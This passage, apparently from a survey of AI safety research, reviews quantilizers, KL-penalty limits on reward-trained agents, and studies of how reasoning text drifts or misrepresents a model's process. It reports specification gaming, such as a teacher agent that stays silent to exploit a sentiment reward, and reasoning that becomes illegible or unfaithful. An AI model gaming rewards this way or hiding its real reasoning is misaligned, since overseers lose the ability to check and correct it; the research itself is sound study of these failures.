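The quantilizer's protection limits its capability. With q = 0.01, the agent does roughly as well as someone who collects 100 people's plans and uses the one that looks best. To match a plan that people would come up with once in a billion attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion, and the bound then lets harm rise a billionfold. Repetition also weakens the bound, because if an agent makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can become 10 billion times as likely. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

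Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better when judged by the real aim. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of people at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

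Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the top-ranked human demonstrations, which makes their behavior easier to trace. For the hopping robot, the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is about 38 recordings, and a reviewer could watch them all. The network trained on those recordings could still behave differently from them. With a language model, nobody could list the top 1% of possible replies to a question.

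### When the reference only imitates people

Both methods assume that the reference is trustworthy, but a language model only approximates how people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may therefore do little to constrain an agent.

They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has too little data on what people do to rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. Training for reward can then make the agent favor those actions. For example, if the imitator gives a 1% chance to something people never do, an agent that matches the imitator exactly will do it 1% of the time. Its divergence from people is then infinite, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero. The designers of POELA had a similar worry about models of doctors' habits.

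The second part of the argument concerns simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts people well can be altered by adding an instruction to pursue the reward above all else once some new event occurs. Until that event, the altered program fits the records as well as the original, so only its extra length lowers its weight. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. By the steps of the proof, an agent that follows the altered program incurs a total penalty of at most 69 nats, however long it runs. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

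They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher and Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in a conversation of 256 tokens.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral predicts more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Behaviour that uses 10 nats corresponds to about one conversation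 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often.

The silent teacher shows that a simple policy can be a bad one. A reviewer could describe its policy in one sentence after reading a few transcripts. The flaw was easy to see in this case, but the budget had not prevented it. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher as more complex than the 20-nat agent's in 96% of cases, and as better in 89%.

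The experiment is good evidence that a small budget can permit behaviour quite unlike the reference's. It supports the full theory less strongly, because nobody can build the idealised imitator and the experiment didn't test whether the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple. The models are also old now.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles deferral. The agent uses every imitator that remains plausible, rather than just one, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one imitator gives actions A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. The agent then takes A 60% of the time and B 20% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 20%. If the true human policy is among the plausible imitators, an agent that stays close to these lowest values is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human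 policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute these lowest values for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the method could limit how far an agent can surpass human ability.

### What training on answers does to the text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

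The training did include a KL penalty, but a very weak one. β was 0.001, so with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula above would let training raise the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. This is only a rough guide, because the algorithm rescales rewards. The company also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400, so the penalty kept the model close to recent versions of itself. We therefore can't tell from R1-Zero what would have happened if the model had been held close to human text.

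For its next model, R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested this reward separately on a smaller model. With the reward, the language stayed consistent during training instead of becoming steadily more mixed. Maths scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. This is the fairest measure of the reward's effect on performance, because only the reward differed. However, the reward captures only a narrow part of readability, since nonsense written entirely in the intended language would earn full marks.

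R1 also learned from thousands of readable examples, and later from reasoning that the company had filtered to remove mixed languages and long paragraphs. The scores, in percent, suggest that the whole package may have cost more:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
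| R1 after training with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The final model did slightly better than R1-Zero on one test and worse on the other two. DeepSeek-AI attributes the early drop to the small number of examples. Too much else changed between the models to estimate from this table how much readability reduces performance.

A 2025 study by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found seemingly meaningless passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from several leading models. Removing those passages made the models considerably less accurate. The passages may therefore help the models reach correct answers, although cutting any text out of the middle could also disrupt what follows. Sullivan and Koller (2026) discuss the study in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* and reproduce a similar passage from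 an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, with lines such as "Ear illusions."

To find out when this happens, they trained three small models on school maths problems, with five runs per method. One method rewarded correct answers, and the other trained the models to imitate worked solutions. They then cut each piece of reasoning short at ten different points and asked three other language models to guess the answer it was heading for, without seeing the question. Llama and Gemma found the reasoning from reward training harder to follow. The difference between the methods, added up over the ten points, was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and it was about as large between versions with similar accuracy. For the third model, Qwen, the difference was close to zero (0.02).

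Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, while the other two models had to learn how. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning becomes harder to read when a model must discover something new. That fits the results, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence, and the readers were small language models rather than people.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift caps the reward a model can reach. The theorem has less bearing on readability than it seems to, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model's drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%, even if it explains every step in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that the meaning of the reasoning has then changed.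 They did not test the theorem experimentally.

### Short reasoning can be harder to use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave two weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Reasoning scores highly if it helps a weaker model all the way through.

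The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for how helpful its reasoning was. More accurate models tended to have less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The published interval around that figure is very narrow, presumably because it reflects the number of texts and not the small number of models. One clear exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and had the most helpful reasoning.

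Helpful reasoning was often long. Kimi's reasoning ranked tenth for brevity and eleventh for avoiding repetition, while Magistral-Small's tied for second in brevity but came last for helpfulness. Shorter reasoning may therefore be harder for a reviewer to check, because it leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs.

### Which steps mattered

Even when a model's written reasoning is clear, it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning. In others, models used a hint in the question but mentioned it less than half the time.

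Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer. They stopped the model after every step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step counted as important if it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the probability, but the second, which led the model to a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

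Other language models that read the reasoning picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than the measurements would allow. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

Much of the reasoning came after the outcome was already likely. When the smallest model Du and colleagues tested worked in its "thinking" mode, which produces hundreds of steps, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without that mode. Important steps were less common on easy problems than on hard ones. Du and colleagues cite other work which found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, the text is most informative on hard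 problems. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that these are also the problems where training on answers alone is most likely to make the text difficult to read.
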